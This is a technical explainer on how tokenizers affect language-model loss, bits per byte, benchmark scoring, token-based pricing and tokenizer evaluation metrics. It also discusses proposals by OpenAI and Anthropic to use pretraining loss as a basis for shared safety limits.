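BPB also inherits an approximation from per-token loss. A tokenizer encodes a text in one way, its canonical tokenization, but the model could write the same text with other tokens. The toy vocabulary from the four-word corpus contains "lo", "low", "es" and "est" as well as single letters. It allows three ways to spell "low" and three ways to spell "est", so there are nine token sequences for "lowest":

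| | "est" | "es", "t" | "e", "s", "t" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"low"** | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
| **"lo", "w"** | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
| **"l", "o", "w"** | 4 tokens | 5 tokens | 6 tokens |

The probability that the model writes "lowest" is the sum over all nine token sequences. The usual loss counts only the canonical sequence, "low" and "est", so it can be too high but never too low. The loss on the word would be too high by 0.01 nats if the canonical sequence had 99% of the total probability, and by 0.69 nats, or one bit, if it had half.

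The error is usually small because longer sequences multiply more probabilities together. Even an untrained model that gave all 260 vocabulary entries equal probability would put more than 99% of the word's probability on the canonical sequence. Training raises this share further because the model normally sees only canonical sequences.

Cao and Rimell (2021) and Chirkova et al. (2023) studied how much the other token sequences for a text add to its probability. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's summary, the canonical tokenization usually carries almost all of the probability, but not always for text outside the training domain or for long, complex words. In those cases, a borrowed vocabulary is also most likely to break text into unusual pieces. The usual BPB may therefore slightly overstate the loss of a model with a mismatched tokenizer, and the error could differ between the two tokenizers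 in a comparison.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible token sequence by brute force is impossible for a text of normal length, since a hundred words that can each be tokenized in nine ways have 9¹⁰⁰ combinations. Several recent methods instead compute exact byte probabilities, including one that Altıntaş and colleagues tried on their version of Gemma 2. Another approach restricts the model to canonical sequences, so that it assigns no probability to the others.

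The canonical score is probably good enough for most comparisons of well-trained models on ordinary text. Relying on it is riskier when the gap between two tokenizers is only a few thousandths of a bit per byte, or when the test text is unlike anything in training.

### Mistakes in calculating bits per byte

Small differences in procedure can change BPB more than the tokenizers do. The most common mistake is to count bytes after the tokenizer has normalized the text. In UTF-8, "é" takes two bytes as one character and three as an "e" followed by a combining accent. If the 1,000-byte text contains 100 of them and model A's tokenizer applies NFD, which separates the accents, the normalized text has 1,100 bytes. Dividing by 1,100 lowers model A's BPB from 0.72 to 0.66, below model B's 0.69, even though model A's predictions have not changed.

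Schaeffer and Koyejo avoid this by counting raw UTF-8 bytes and applying no normalization. But counting the original bytes is not enough if a tokenizer loses information. If a tokenizer turns "x²" into "x2", its model doesn't have to predict the difference, and if it deletes characters, as the *TokEval* tokenizers without curly braces do, its model doesn't have to predict those characters. Before comparing losses, a developer should check that decoding reproduces the test text exactly.

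Averaging is another source of error. Suppose that a test set has one document of 100 bytes and one of 900:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| BPB on the short document | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| BPB on the long document | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| Total bits ÷ total bytes | 0.73 | 0.755 |

Model D wins if the researcher averages the two scores, and model C wins if the researcher divides the total loss by the total length. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that averaging per-document scores also no longer guarantees that the true distribution scores best, unless all documents have the same length. A model could then improve its score by overestimating the probability of short documents.

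How a researcher handles the start and end of a text matters most when the text is short. A model needs some context before the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. The researcher must also decide whether to count the loss from predicting the end, and make the same choice for every model. An extra 5 bits on an average Chinese sentence of 124 bytes adds 0.04 to the BPB, about as much as training the tokenizer on English alone added to the 31-language average of Meister and colleagues.

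When researchers measure the loss on an answer that follows a prompt, a token may span the boundary between the two. The usual method encodes the prompt alone and counts its tokens, then encodes the prompt with the answer, skips that many tokens, and measures the loss on the rest. If adding the answer changes how the tokenizer splits the prompt, the measured tokens can miss part of the answer or include part of the prompt. Among the tokenizers Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this way, it happened only with those of TokenMonster and BLOOM.

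Setting context length in tokens can also skew the comparison. If a researcher cuts long documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens, the model with longer tokens has more text to base its predictions on. That is a real advantage in use, but a comparison meant to isolate prediction should give both models the same bytes.

Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that several older published scores on enwik8, a standard extract from Wikipedia, are labelled as bits per character but are in bits per byte. The two units differ little for English, but for Russian, whose letters take two bytes each, they would differ by nearly a factor of two.

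### OpenAI's loss curve

The question of what to divide a loss by became part of a debate about AI policy in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), is dated 22 November and includes a chart of OpenAI's own progress. He proposes that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

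METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed the chart two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). According to this analysis, the chart shows the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

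Evaluating models on the same text removes many difficulties, but different tokenizers can still split that text into different numbers of tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for per-token loss, which is how Raschka (2026) explains the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o.

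The scale of the chart suggests that its values are losses per token. The Chinese news site DoNews gives some of the values, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If these were bits per byte, GPT-4's loss on code would be more than twice that of the 1.27-billion-parameter models in *TokEval*, which scored about 0.38. OpenAI's private code may be harder to predict than public code, but probably not by that much. OpenAI could still have corrected for tokenizer differences by dividing every model's total loss by the number of tokens one reference tokenizer produces.

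Without a correction, a small change in token count would matter a great deal in the early part of the curve. Suppose o200k needed 2.5% fewer tokens than cl100k for OpenAI's code. A model with GPT-4's predictions but the o200k tokenizer would then score 0.933 instead of 0.91, and that increase of 0.023 would cancel out a year's progress at the earlier rate. If o200k needed 2.5% more tokens, the chart would show a year of progress that had not happened. Either is possible, since Hayase and colleagues estimate that OpenAI shifted the emphasis of its tokenizer's training data from code towards languages other than English.

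The same change cannot explain the acceleration. OpenAI introduced o200k in May 2024, almost two years before the curve steepened, and still used it for GPT-5. Only a second tokenizer change, close to February 2026, could have distorted the recent slope, and it would have had to be large. To lower the per-token loss from 0.9 to 0.8 without better prediction, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 12.5% more tokens. The factor of 7.1 is less certain than the acceleration itself, because it is calculated by dividing by the small earlier slope, which a modest error could change by a large proportion.

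### Anthropic's curve and the proposed limits

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which charts the company's own pretraining losses separately from OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it that a complete system of limits would have to address.

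The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that developers evaluate on different datasets, which makes direct comparison difficult. Even on the same text, the difference in tokenizers would be a serious obstacle. In Serval's count, the tokenizer of recent Claude models produced more than 1.5 times as many tokens for the same English sentences as any other tokenizer in the count, including o200k. If a Claude model and an OpenAI model gave those sentences the same probability, the Claude model's per-token loss would be more than a third lower.

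thezvi suggests that the numbers need not be comparable between companies at first, because the path within one family of models matters most. That works only while the family keeps its tokenizer. When Anthropic switched to a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens, for Claude Opus 4.7, a model with unchanged predictions would have shown a per-token loss about 23% lower. OpenAI's fall from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to the 0.76 at which, 杨 reports, its models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics is also 23%. A chart of total loss divided by bytes would not move when the tokenizer changed, unless the predictions did.

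A limit on per-token loss would also be easy to evade. The limit is meant to stop developers from pushing the loss below an agreed value, but a developer could make the loss look higher by using longer tokens. Arcee needed about 29% fewer tokens for English with SuperBPE, and spreading the same total loss over 29% fewer tokens raises the per-token loss by about 41%.

Agreeing on BPB, measured on the same raw bytes, would close this loophole. A smaller one would remain if evaluators scored only canonical token sequences, because a model that spread its probability over other tokenizations of the same text would appear worse than it is. Some ways to distort perplexity do not involve tokenizers. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text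 containing a Z.

### A comparison across open models

Researchers can measure models from different developers on the same text if the weights are public. Ivanov did this for the base versions of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The aim was to find out how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same, because a limit on perplexity would not restrain those improvements. Ivanov collected text newer than all the models' training data and normalized log-perplexity to make it independent of the tokenizer.

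A linear formula then used this normalized log-perplexity and the release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It explained 90% of the variance in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rise at a fixed perplexity was about 52% of that pace.

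The normalization matters for this estimate because the 19 models do not all share a tokenizer. Without it, a model with short tokens would seem to predict better than it does, and the formula would wrongly attribute part of the difference between tokenizers to pretraining. The post does not describe the normalization method, though Ivanov published the code. Dividing by bytes would compare how well the models predict the text, but subtracting a baseline for each tokenizer would compare something else and could change the estimate.

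Ivanov calculated perplexity separately on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the main result changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, because tokenizers that encode prose compactly often encode code inefficiently, so a large remaining tokenizer effect would probably have made the three results differ. However, with only 19 models, the confidence interval for the 52% runs from 35% to 75%, so even a moderate effect could go undetected.

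## How does the tokenizer affect benchmark scores and token counts?

The tokenizer can affect a benchmark score even though the score only counts correct answers. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, and those probabilities depend on how the tokenizer splits the prompt and the answers. Price, speed and context length depend on the tokenizer more directly, because developers state all three in tokens.

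### Scoring the letter or the answer

One question in ARC-Easy is which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. The options are safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron.

In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The researcher compares the model's probabilities for " A", " B", " C" and " D" and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as " breathing mask". The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

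The two formats can give very different results for the same model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) maintain lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, they compare the formats on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions:

| Model | Answer text | Option letter |
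|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy with answer text but 26.5% with letters, where guessing would score about 25%. Biderman and colleagues looked at its outputs and concluded that it had failed to follow the letter format, so the low score is weak evidence of its knowledge.

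When multiple-choice answers are scored by letter, the tokenizer has little effect on which option a model picks, because each letter is normally one token. But small models often cannot answer by letter. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 49 models of about one billion parameters from the two sets that came with *TokSuite* and *TokEval*, and all of them scored at chance on letters. Controlled tokenizer experiments at that size therefore have to score the answer text, where the tokenizer matters more.

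### Dividing by length

Adding log probabilities favours short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. Researchers therefore often divide the total by the answer's length, and the unit of length can decide which answer wins. Suppose a model gives the four options these log probabilities, in nats, and the byte counts include the space before each answer:

| Option | Bytes | Tokens | Total | Per token | Per byte |
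|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety goggles | 15 | 3 | −9.0 | −3.00 | −0.60 |
| breathing mask | 15 | 2 | −6.0 | −3.00 | −0.40 |
| rubber gloves | 14 | 3 | −6.6 | −2.20 | −0.47 |
| lead apron | 11 | 2 | −5.5 | −2.75 | −0.50 |

The option with the highest score counts as the answer. The lead apron has the highest total score, the rubber gloves have the highest score per token, and the breathing mask, which is the correct answer, has the highest score per byte.

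The gloves option scores highest per token only because this tokenizer splits " gloves" into two pieces, which spreads the same loss over more tokens. If a second model gave each option the same probability as the first model does, but its tokenizer kept " gloves" whole, the gloves would score −3.30 per token and the lead apron would score highest. Per-token scoring would therefore select different answers for the two models, even though their probabilities and per-byte scores are identical.

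For this reason, lm-evaluation-harness does not report per-token scores, as EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains. OpenAI used per-token scores for most tasks when it evaluated GPT-3, but for three benchmarks, including ARC, it subtracted the log probability of the answer without the question. If " lead apron" scored −6.0 after a bare "Answer:" and " breathing mask" scored −9.0, the question would have raised the score of " lead apron" by 0.5 nats and that of " breathing mask" by 3.0, so this method would choose " breathing mask".

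Descriptions of the harness differ on how it calculates its length-normalized score, `acc_norm`. EleutherAI's post and Biderman and colleagues describe it as a score per byte. The current documentation, *Metrics*, defines it as a score per character and lists the score per byte separately as `acc_bytes`. The two scores are identical for unaccented English. In a Russian question, an option in Latin letters, such as a brand name, has about half as many bytes as a Russian word of the same length, so dividing by bytes puts the Latin option at a disadvantage.

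### Where the prompt ends

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. If a prompt ends in a space, that space becomes its own token, and the model has to continue with "mask" instead of the " mask" it would normally have seen.

This is one case of what Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call the partial token problem. When they gave a small Llama 3.2 model the text " natural language processin", it assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training it had always seen " processing" as a single token, so the pieces " process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing". The complete phrase was about 30 million times less probable when split this way than when the tokenizer encoded it all at once.

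English prompts usually avoid the problem if they end with a complete word and no space, because pretokenization stops tokens from running across the next space. Other kinds of text offer less protection. Xu and colleagues measured how often the end of a word, or of a punctuation mark in code, falls inside a token:

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
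| Qwen3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 68.1% |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.1% | 5.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 have identical figures for all six programming languages in the study, probably because all three tokenizers descend from cl100k. Developers who reuse a vocabulary and its splitting rules also inherit the places where a prompt can go wrong.

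Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut at the end of a word but in the middle of a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when they moved the cut back to the previous token boundary. Larger models did no better and often did worse.

Token healing worked for one of Dagan and colleagues' code models but had mixed results here. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "Hello, worl" as "Hello, worlwide". Token healing removes the last token, but this doesn't help because the model's most likely replacement is the same "l". Methods that account for every token sequence consistent with the prompt are more reliable, and one raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100%.

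Even the space before an answer letter can change which model leads a ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on MMLU in two ways, with the space as a separate token at the end of the prompt and with the space joined to the letter:

| Model | Space separate | Space joined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

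All 15 models scored higher with the space joined, and Qwen overtook Llama for first place. On HellaSwag, Qwen's accuracy rose by more than 11 points. The paper recommends joining the space, which is also how a tokenizer would normally encode the finished text. The effect was much smaller when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, at 69.6% against 70.1%. It disappeared when the options were labeled with numbers, because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

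By default, lm-evaluation-harness puts one space between prompt and answer, and its guide *Your First Task* warns users not to add another. According to *Chat Templates*, it drops that space when it applies a chat template, the markers that show a chat model who is speaking. The same benchmark can therefore score " B" with a leading space for a base model and "B" without one for its chat version.

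The character that separates worked examples in a prompt can also change scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied this character and found that MMLU scores moved by 16 to 29 points. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a line break, and Gemma 2 9B with an exclamation mark. The experiment does not show how much of this effect comes from tokenization, since a model may also have learned what a particular character usually means. Even so, a one-point difference between two tokenizers is hard to trust if the researcher tried only one prompt.

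### Does a lower loss mean a better score?

If bits per byte (BPB) predicted benchmark scores, developers could choose a tokenizer by loss and avoid most of these difficulties. Schaeffer and Koyejo first checked the idea on untrained models, which give every token the same probability. When MMLU is scored by answer letter, all four options tie and the software picks the first, so accuracy at every vocabulary size is 22.95%, the share of questions whose answer is A. BPB, however, depends on the vocabulary size V. Once " B" is a single two-byte token, its BPB is half of log₂ V, which rises from 4.34 at 413 entries to 10 at 1,048,576.

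They then turned to Meister's trained models and their 85 tokenizers. They measured BPB on each benchmark's own problems and reference answers and compared it with the score on the same benchmark. If a lower BPB went with a better score, the correlation would be strongly negative:

| Benchmark | Correlation of BPB with score | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English grammar) | +0.02 | 0.90 |
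| MBPP (programming) | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Even on GSM8K, BPB accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores.

The last column matters because noisy scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. If scores spread k times as widely across tokenizers as across repeated runs, then

strongest possible correlation = √(1 − 1/k²)

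These scores spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely as noise alone would spread them. At 1.2, noise in the scores limits their correlation with BPB to 0.55, and noise in BPB lowers that limit to 0.51. Each correlation is less than half of its limit, so noise explains only part of the weakness.

One objection is that developers should measure BPB on held-out pretraining text rather than on the benchmark. BPB measured that way has a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, compared with −0.22 for BPB on the text of GSM8K itself. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that the correlation depends on which text the researcher picks. BPB on multilingual text, for example, has a rank correlation of +0.36 with MBPP scores, meaning that tokenizers with higher loss tended to do better.

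Bits per byte (BPB) does not measure mathematical ability, but it may still help a developer choose a tokenizer because it can help predict GSM8K scores. It helps least when tokenizers have similar scores and the choice is hardest. Among tokenizers whose GSM8K scores differed by less than the run-to-run noise, the one with lower held-out BPB scored higher in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

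### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak link by splitting the cost of a correct answer, in bits, into three terms:

- **Format:** the cost of giving any of the offered answers, rather than some other text.
- **Decision:** the cost of choosing the correct one among them.
- **Rendering:** the cost of the exact wording, once the model has settled on the correct answer.

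In symbols, where F means that the response is one of the offered answers:

cost = −log₂ P(F) − log₂ P(correct option, given F) − log₂ P(exact wording, given the correct option)

For the mold question, converting the four totals in the table back to probabilities and adding them gives 0.0080, so the format term is −log₂ 0.0080, or 6.96 bits. The breathing mask accounts for 31% of that sum, so the decision term is 1.70 bits. The rendering term is zero because each option has only one wording. The three terms total 8.66 bits, or 0.58 bits per byte over 15 bytes.

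Suppose a model with another tokenizer gave all four options twice the probability. The format term would fall by one bit and BPB would fall to 0.51, a large improvement by the standards of tokenizer experiments. But the lead apron would still have the highest total, so the model would still get the question wrong. If the researcher instead divides each total by the answer's length, doubling every probability helps short answers slightly more and can occasionally change the winner.

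Across the 49 models, tokenizers mostly affected the format term. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored the models on MMLU, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using both answer letters and answer text. For each of the sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and format, they estimated how much the decision term changes when BPB differs by one unit between tokenizers. With answer text, the decision term changed by 0.03 to 0.46, and the format term accounted for the rest of the one-unit difference. The change was smaller with letters, but those results add little because models that are guessing have no real decision to measure.

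HellaSwag had the highest figure, 0.46. People wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that predicts human writing better gains more on the correct ending than on the wrong ones. Most of the effect remained when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passage the ending was supposed to complete.

The decision term can predict accuracy better than the total that includes it. Across the 24 *TokEval* tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the total. On MMLU the two did about equally well, at −0.43 and −0.47. According to its *Evaluation Overview*, Marin, an open project for training language models, already tracks the decision term, with its sign reversed, alongside BPB.

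When many texts count as correct, the loss depends on the rendering, meaning which correct text the benchmark uses as its reference. For example, a program that ends in "return a + b" passes the same tests as one that ends in "return b + a", but the two can have different losses. Nobody can calculate rendering's contribution to the loss exactly for GSM8K or HumanEval, because there are too many correct solutions to add up their probabilities. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can both ignore wording and give its best value only to the true distribution over exact texts.

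All 49 models are small, and it is unclear whether the split would look the same in a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

### Counting letters

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A model asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" receives the word as three numbers, which don't show its spelling. It can answer only if it has learned from other text, such as spelled-out words or typing errors, that the first token contains one "r" and the last contains two.

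CUTE, a 2024 benchmark by Lukas Edman and colleagues, tests separately whether models know how their tokens are spelled and whether they can use that knowledge. Some tasks ask a model to spell a word or say whether it contains a certain letter. Others ask it to insert, delete, replace or swap letters in a word, or to do the same with whole words in a sentence. If a model can swap two words but not two letters, it has understood the instruction, so its difficulty is with the letters. Schaeffer and Koyejo summarize this and an earlier study as showing that models know how their tokens are spelled but fail at many manipulations of characters.

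These results predate the reasoning models in common use today, which can work around the problem. A reasoning model can write out a word with each letter as a separate token, then count the letters. A model that can run code can count them with a program. A correct count from such a model shows that the whole system can do the task, but not that its vocabulary makes spelling easy. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, a researcher would have to forbid intermediate steps and compare models that differ only in their tokenizers.

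### Prices and limits in tokens

Per-token prices are comparable between two models only if their tokenizers produce similar token counts for the same text. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, introduced a model with a new tokenizer at the same price as its predecessor, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The company estimated that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Text that cost $5 to send to the earlier model would cost between $5 and $6.75.

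Some text falls outside that range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 5,039 tokens in a long system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) with the old tokenizer and 7,335 with the new one, 1.46 times as many.

The effect on a user's bill also depends on how much the model writes. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many developers' models, examined usage that had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, reports that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except for short prompts. That increase reflects both the tokenizer and changes in the model's behaviour, since Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings. Anthropic also reports that the model used tokens more efficiently on an internal programming test, despite the new tokenizer. This is possible if the model writes less text,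 even if each sentence needs more tokens.

Differences between developers can be larger. At the same listed price, English text would cost about 1.6 times as much with the tokenizer of recent Claude models as with the others in Serval's count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an input price of $8 per million tokens. If the model uses that tokenizer, a competitor using one of the others could charge about $12.70 per million tokens and the same English text would cost the same. Discounts don't change this ratio because they still apply per token. For example, Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price per token when Claude Opus 5.5 rereads stored text.

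The same arithmetic applies to limits and speed:

| | 0.25 tokens per byte | 0.34 tokens per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a 200,000-token context | 800,000 bytes | 588,000 bytes |
| Text in an 8,000-token answer | 32,000 bytes | 23,500 bytes |
| Writing speed at 80 tokens per second | 320 bytes per second | 235 bytes per second |

Token limits can affect benchmark scores. If a test stops every answer after a fixed number of tokens, a model with shorter tokens can write less text before the cutoff and may lose points for an unfinished solution. A test of recall from "100,000 tokens" of context gives that model less text to search, which makes its task easier. When two models' reasoning lengths are compared in tokens, the difference may partly come from their tokenizers.

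### What a fair comparison should report

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code and full prompts, because seemingly minor choices can change which model scores highest. They cite a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU ranked the same models differently. When models have different tokenizers, a report should also state whether it scored answer letters or answer text, what it divided the scores by, and whether the space between prompt and answer was counted as part of the prompt or the answer. Giving results in both formats would show whether a low score comes from the format. These details matter most for open models, since many commercial services do not provide the probabilities that this kind of scoring needs. For models without available probabilities, researchers have to score generated answers, so they should report any limit on answer length.

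Error bars should include the sources of variation that matter for the comparison. The standard error that lm-evaluation-harness prints accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. For a model that solves 16% of HumanEval's 164 problems, that standard error is about 2.9 percentage points.

Costs and limits should be measured in a unit that does not change with the tokenizer. For a fixed text, that can be the price per million bytes, measured separately for English, code and any other languages the model will serve. For tasks the model performs, the price per completed task is better because it also reflects how much the model writes.

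## How can a developer test a tokenizer's fit, and change it?

A developer can run a tokenizer on sample text in minutes, before training a model with it. The Apertus team chose Tekken this way, using intrinsic metrics, which measure only the tokenizer. Researchers disagree about how well these metrics predict the quality of a finished model. A developer who finds a poor fit before pretraining can learn a new vocabulary. After pretraining, the developer can extend the vocabulary, replace it or keep it.

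### Four metrics on a small corpus

Compression rate is the inverse of tokens per byte. Tokens per word, often called fertility, works best for languages that put spaces between words. Vocabulary use is the share of entries that occur at least once in a text, and Rényi efficiency measures how evenly the text uses them:

compression rate = bytes ÷ tokens

tokens per word = tokens ÷ words

vocabulary use = entries that occur in the text ÷ all entries

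Rényi efficiency = −log₂(Σ pᵢ²) ÷ log₂ V

Here pᵢ is entry i's share of the tokens in the text, and V is the vocabulary size. The sum is the probability that two tokens drawn at random from the text are the same. If every entry were equally common, the sum would be 1/V and the efficiency would be 1.

The toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" has 16 words and 79 bytes. After four merges it contains eight different tokens: "w" and "est" nine times each, "e" eight times, "low" seven, "n" six, "i" and "d" three each, and "r" twice. The probability of drawing the same token twice is 333 ÷ 47², or 0.151, so the Rényi efficiency is 2.73 ÷ 8.02, or 0.34.

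| Metric | Single bytes | After four merges |
|---|---|---|
| Compression rate | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Tokens per word | 4.94 | 2.94 |
| Vocabulary use | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Rényi efficiency | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The merges shorten the text, but it then has fewer distinct tokens and uses the vocabulary slightly less evenly. Metrics can therefore give conflicting results for the same change, even on four words.

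Improving a tokenizer metric does not always improve the model. Meister, Zouhar and colleagues found in 2023 that tokenizers with higher Rényi efficiency gave better machine translation. Cognetta and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could raise a tokenizer's Rényi efficiency as far as they liked while the model got worse.

TokEval, Meister's software library, computes these four metrics and others aimed at particular kinds of text. One compares where a tokenizer splits a number with the ideal splits, which group the digits in threes from the right. In 8302080, the ideal splits come after the first and fourth digits. Grouping from the left splits after the third and sixth digits, so it scores 0. Splitting the number into single digits makes six splits, including both ideal ones, which gives a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and a combined score (F1) of 0.5.

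The library also runs sixteen pass-or-fail checks on each tokenizer, such as whether decoding reproduces the text and whether the vocabulary covers every byte. These would catch faults like T5's missing curly braces. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* describes a similar check for vocabulary entries that merges can never produce, which encodes the text of each entry on its own and tests whether the result is that single entry. Llama 3's tokenizer can still produce some entries that fail this check, because it looks up whole chunks in the vocabulary before it starts merging.

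### What the metrics predicted in TokEval

To find out which metrics are useful, Meister trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizers. Forty-four were new, with about 128,000 entries each, and the other two came from Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo. The table shows rank correlations between some of the metrics and the models' results. The first and third columns cover 29 of the new tokenizers, and the two code columns cover 19 of those. Bold marks correlations that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

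| Metric | BPB, 31 languages | BPB, code | BLiMP (English grammar) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | **−0.80** | −0.49 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Compression rate | **−0.51** | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tokens per word | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| Vocabulary use | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Digit grouping | −0.41 | **−0.62** | **−0.51** | 0.21 |

Lower BPB is better, so the −0.80 means that models whose tokenizers used tokens more evenly tended to predict text better. None of the four general metrics significantly predicted grammar or programming scores.

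The correlation between digit grouping and grammar scores is probably accidental. The five Unigram tokenizers all split numbers into single digits, so they share a mediocre digit score, and their models have some of the highest grammar scores. The Unigram algorithm probably explains both the digit score and the grammar scores. With only 29 tokenizers, such coincidences are easy to mistake for causes. Removing one Unigram tokenizer made the correlation non-significant.

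The choice of test text can reverse a result. Across 215 languages, 184 of which neither the tokenizer nor the model had seen in training, tokenizers that split words into *more* tokens had lower BPB (−0.57). Meister suggests that when a vocabulary doesn't cover a language, the tokenizer splits its text into short pieces and the model spreads its probability widely. In this explanation, a broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words from the training languages, and the model makes confident wrong guesses, which raise BPB more. A developer who averages over languages that the model will never learn could therefore choose the worse tokenizer for the languages it will learn.

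Meister also used the metrics to predict four results for each of the two existing tokenizers, which had not been used to fit the formulas. Six of the eight results fell within the 90% prediction intervals. The predicted ranking was much less accurate. The formula ranked Llama 3's tokenizer first of 40 by BPB on the held-out training mixture, but the tokenizer actually ranked 21st.

This is difficult partly because good tokenizers differ very little. The 20 best custom tokenizers fall within 0.0069 BPB of each other on that mixture, while retraining one model with a new seed typically changes its score by 0.0011 BPB. Meister recommends using the metrics to discard poor candidates, then training models to choose among the rest.

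### Small models as a test for large ones

Lotz and colleagues asked whether those training runs could be small. For each of their six tokenizers, they trained one model with about 350 million parameters and one with 2.7 billion. Most of the small models needed about 85% fewer GPU hours than the large ones.

The small models predicted the larger ones' ranking well for translation. After further training on translations between English and four other languages, the average errors were as follows, with lower scores better:

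| Tokenizer | 350 million parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Falcon | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| cl100k | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2 | 14.5 | 9.6 |

Only Falcon's tokenizer and cl100k swapped ranks, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.87. The small model with Aya's tokenizer translated better than the large one with GPT-2's. The correlations for English multiple-choice questions (0.33) and English summaries (−0.07) were not significant. Lotz and colleagues had found that the tokenizer hardly matters for those tasks, so there was little difference to detect.

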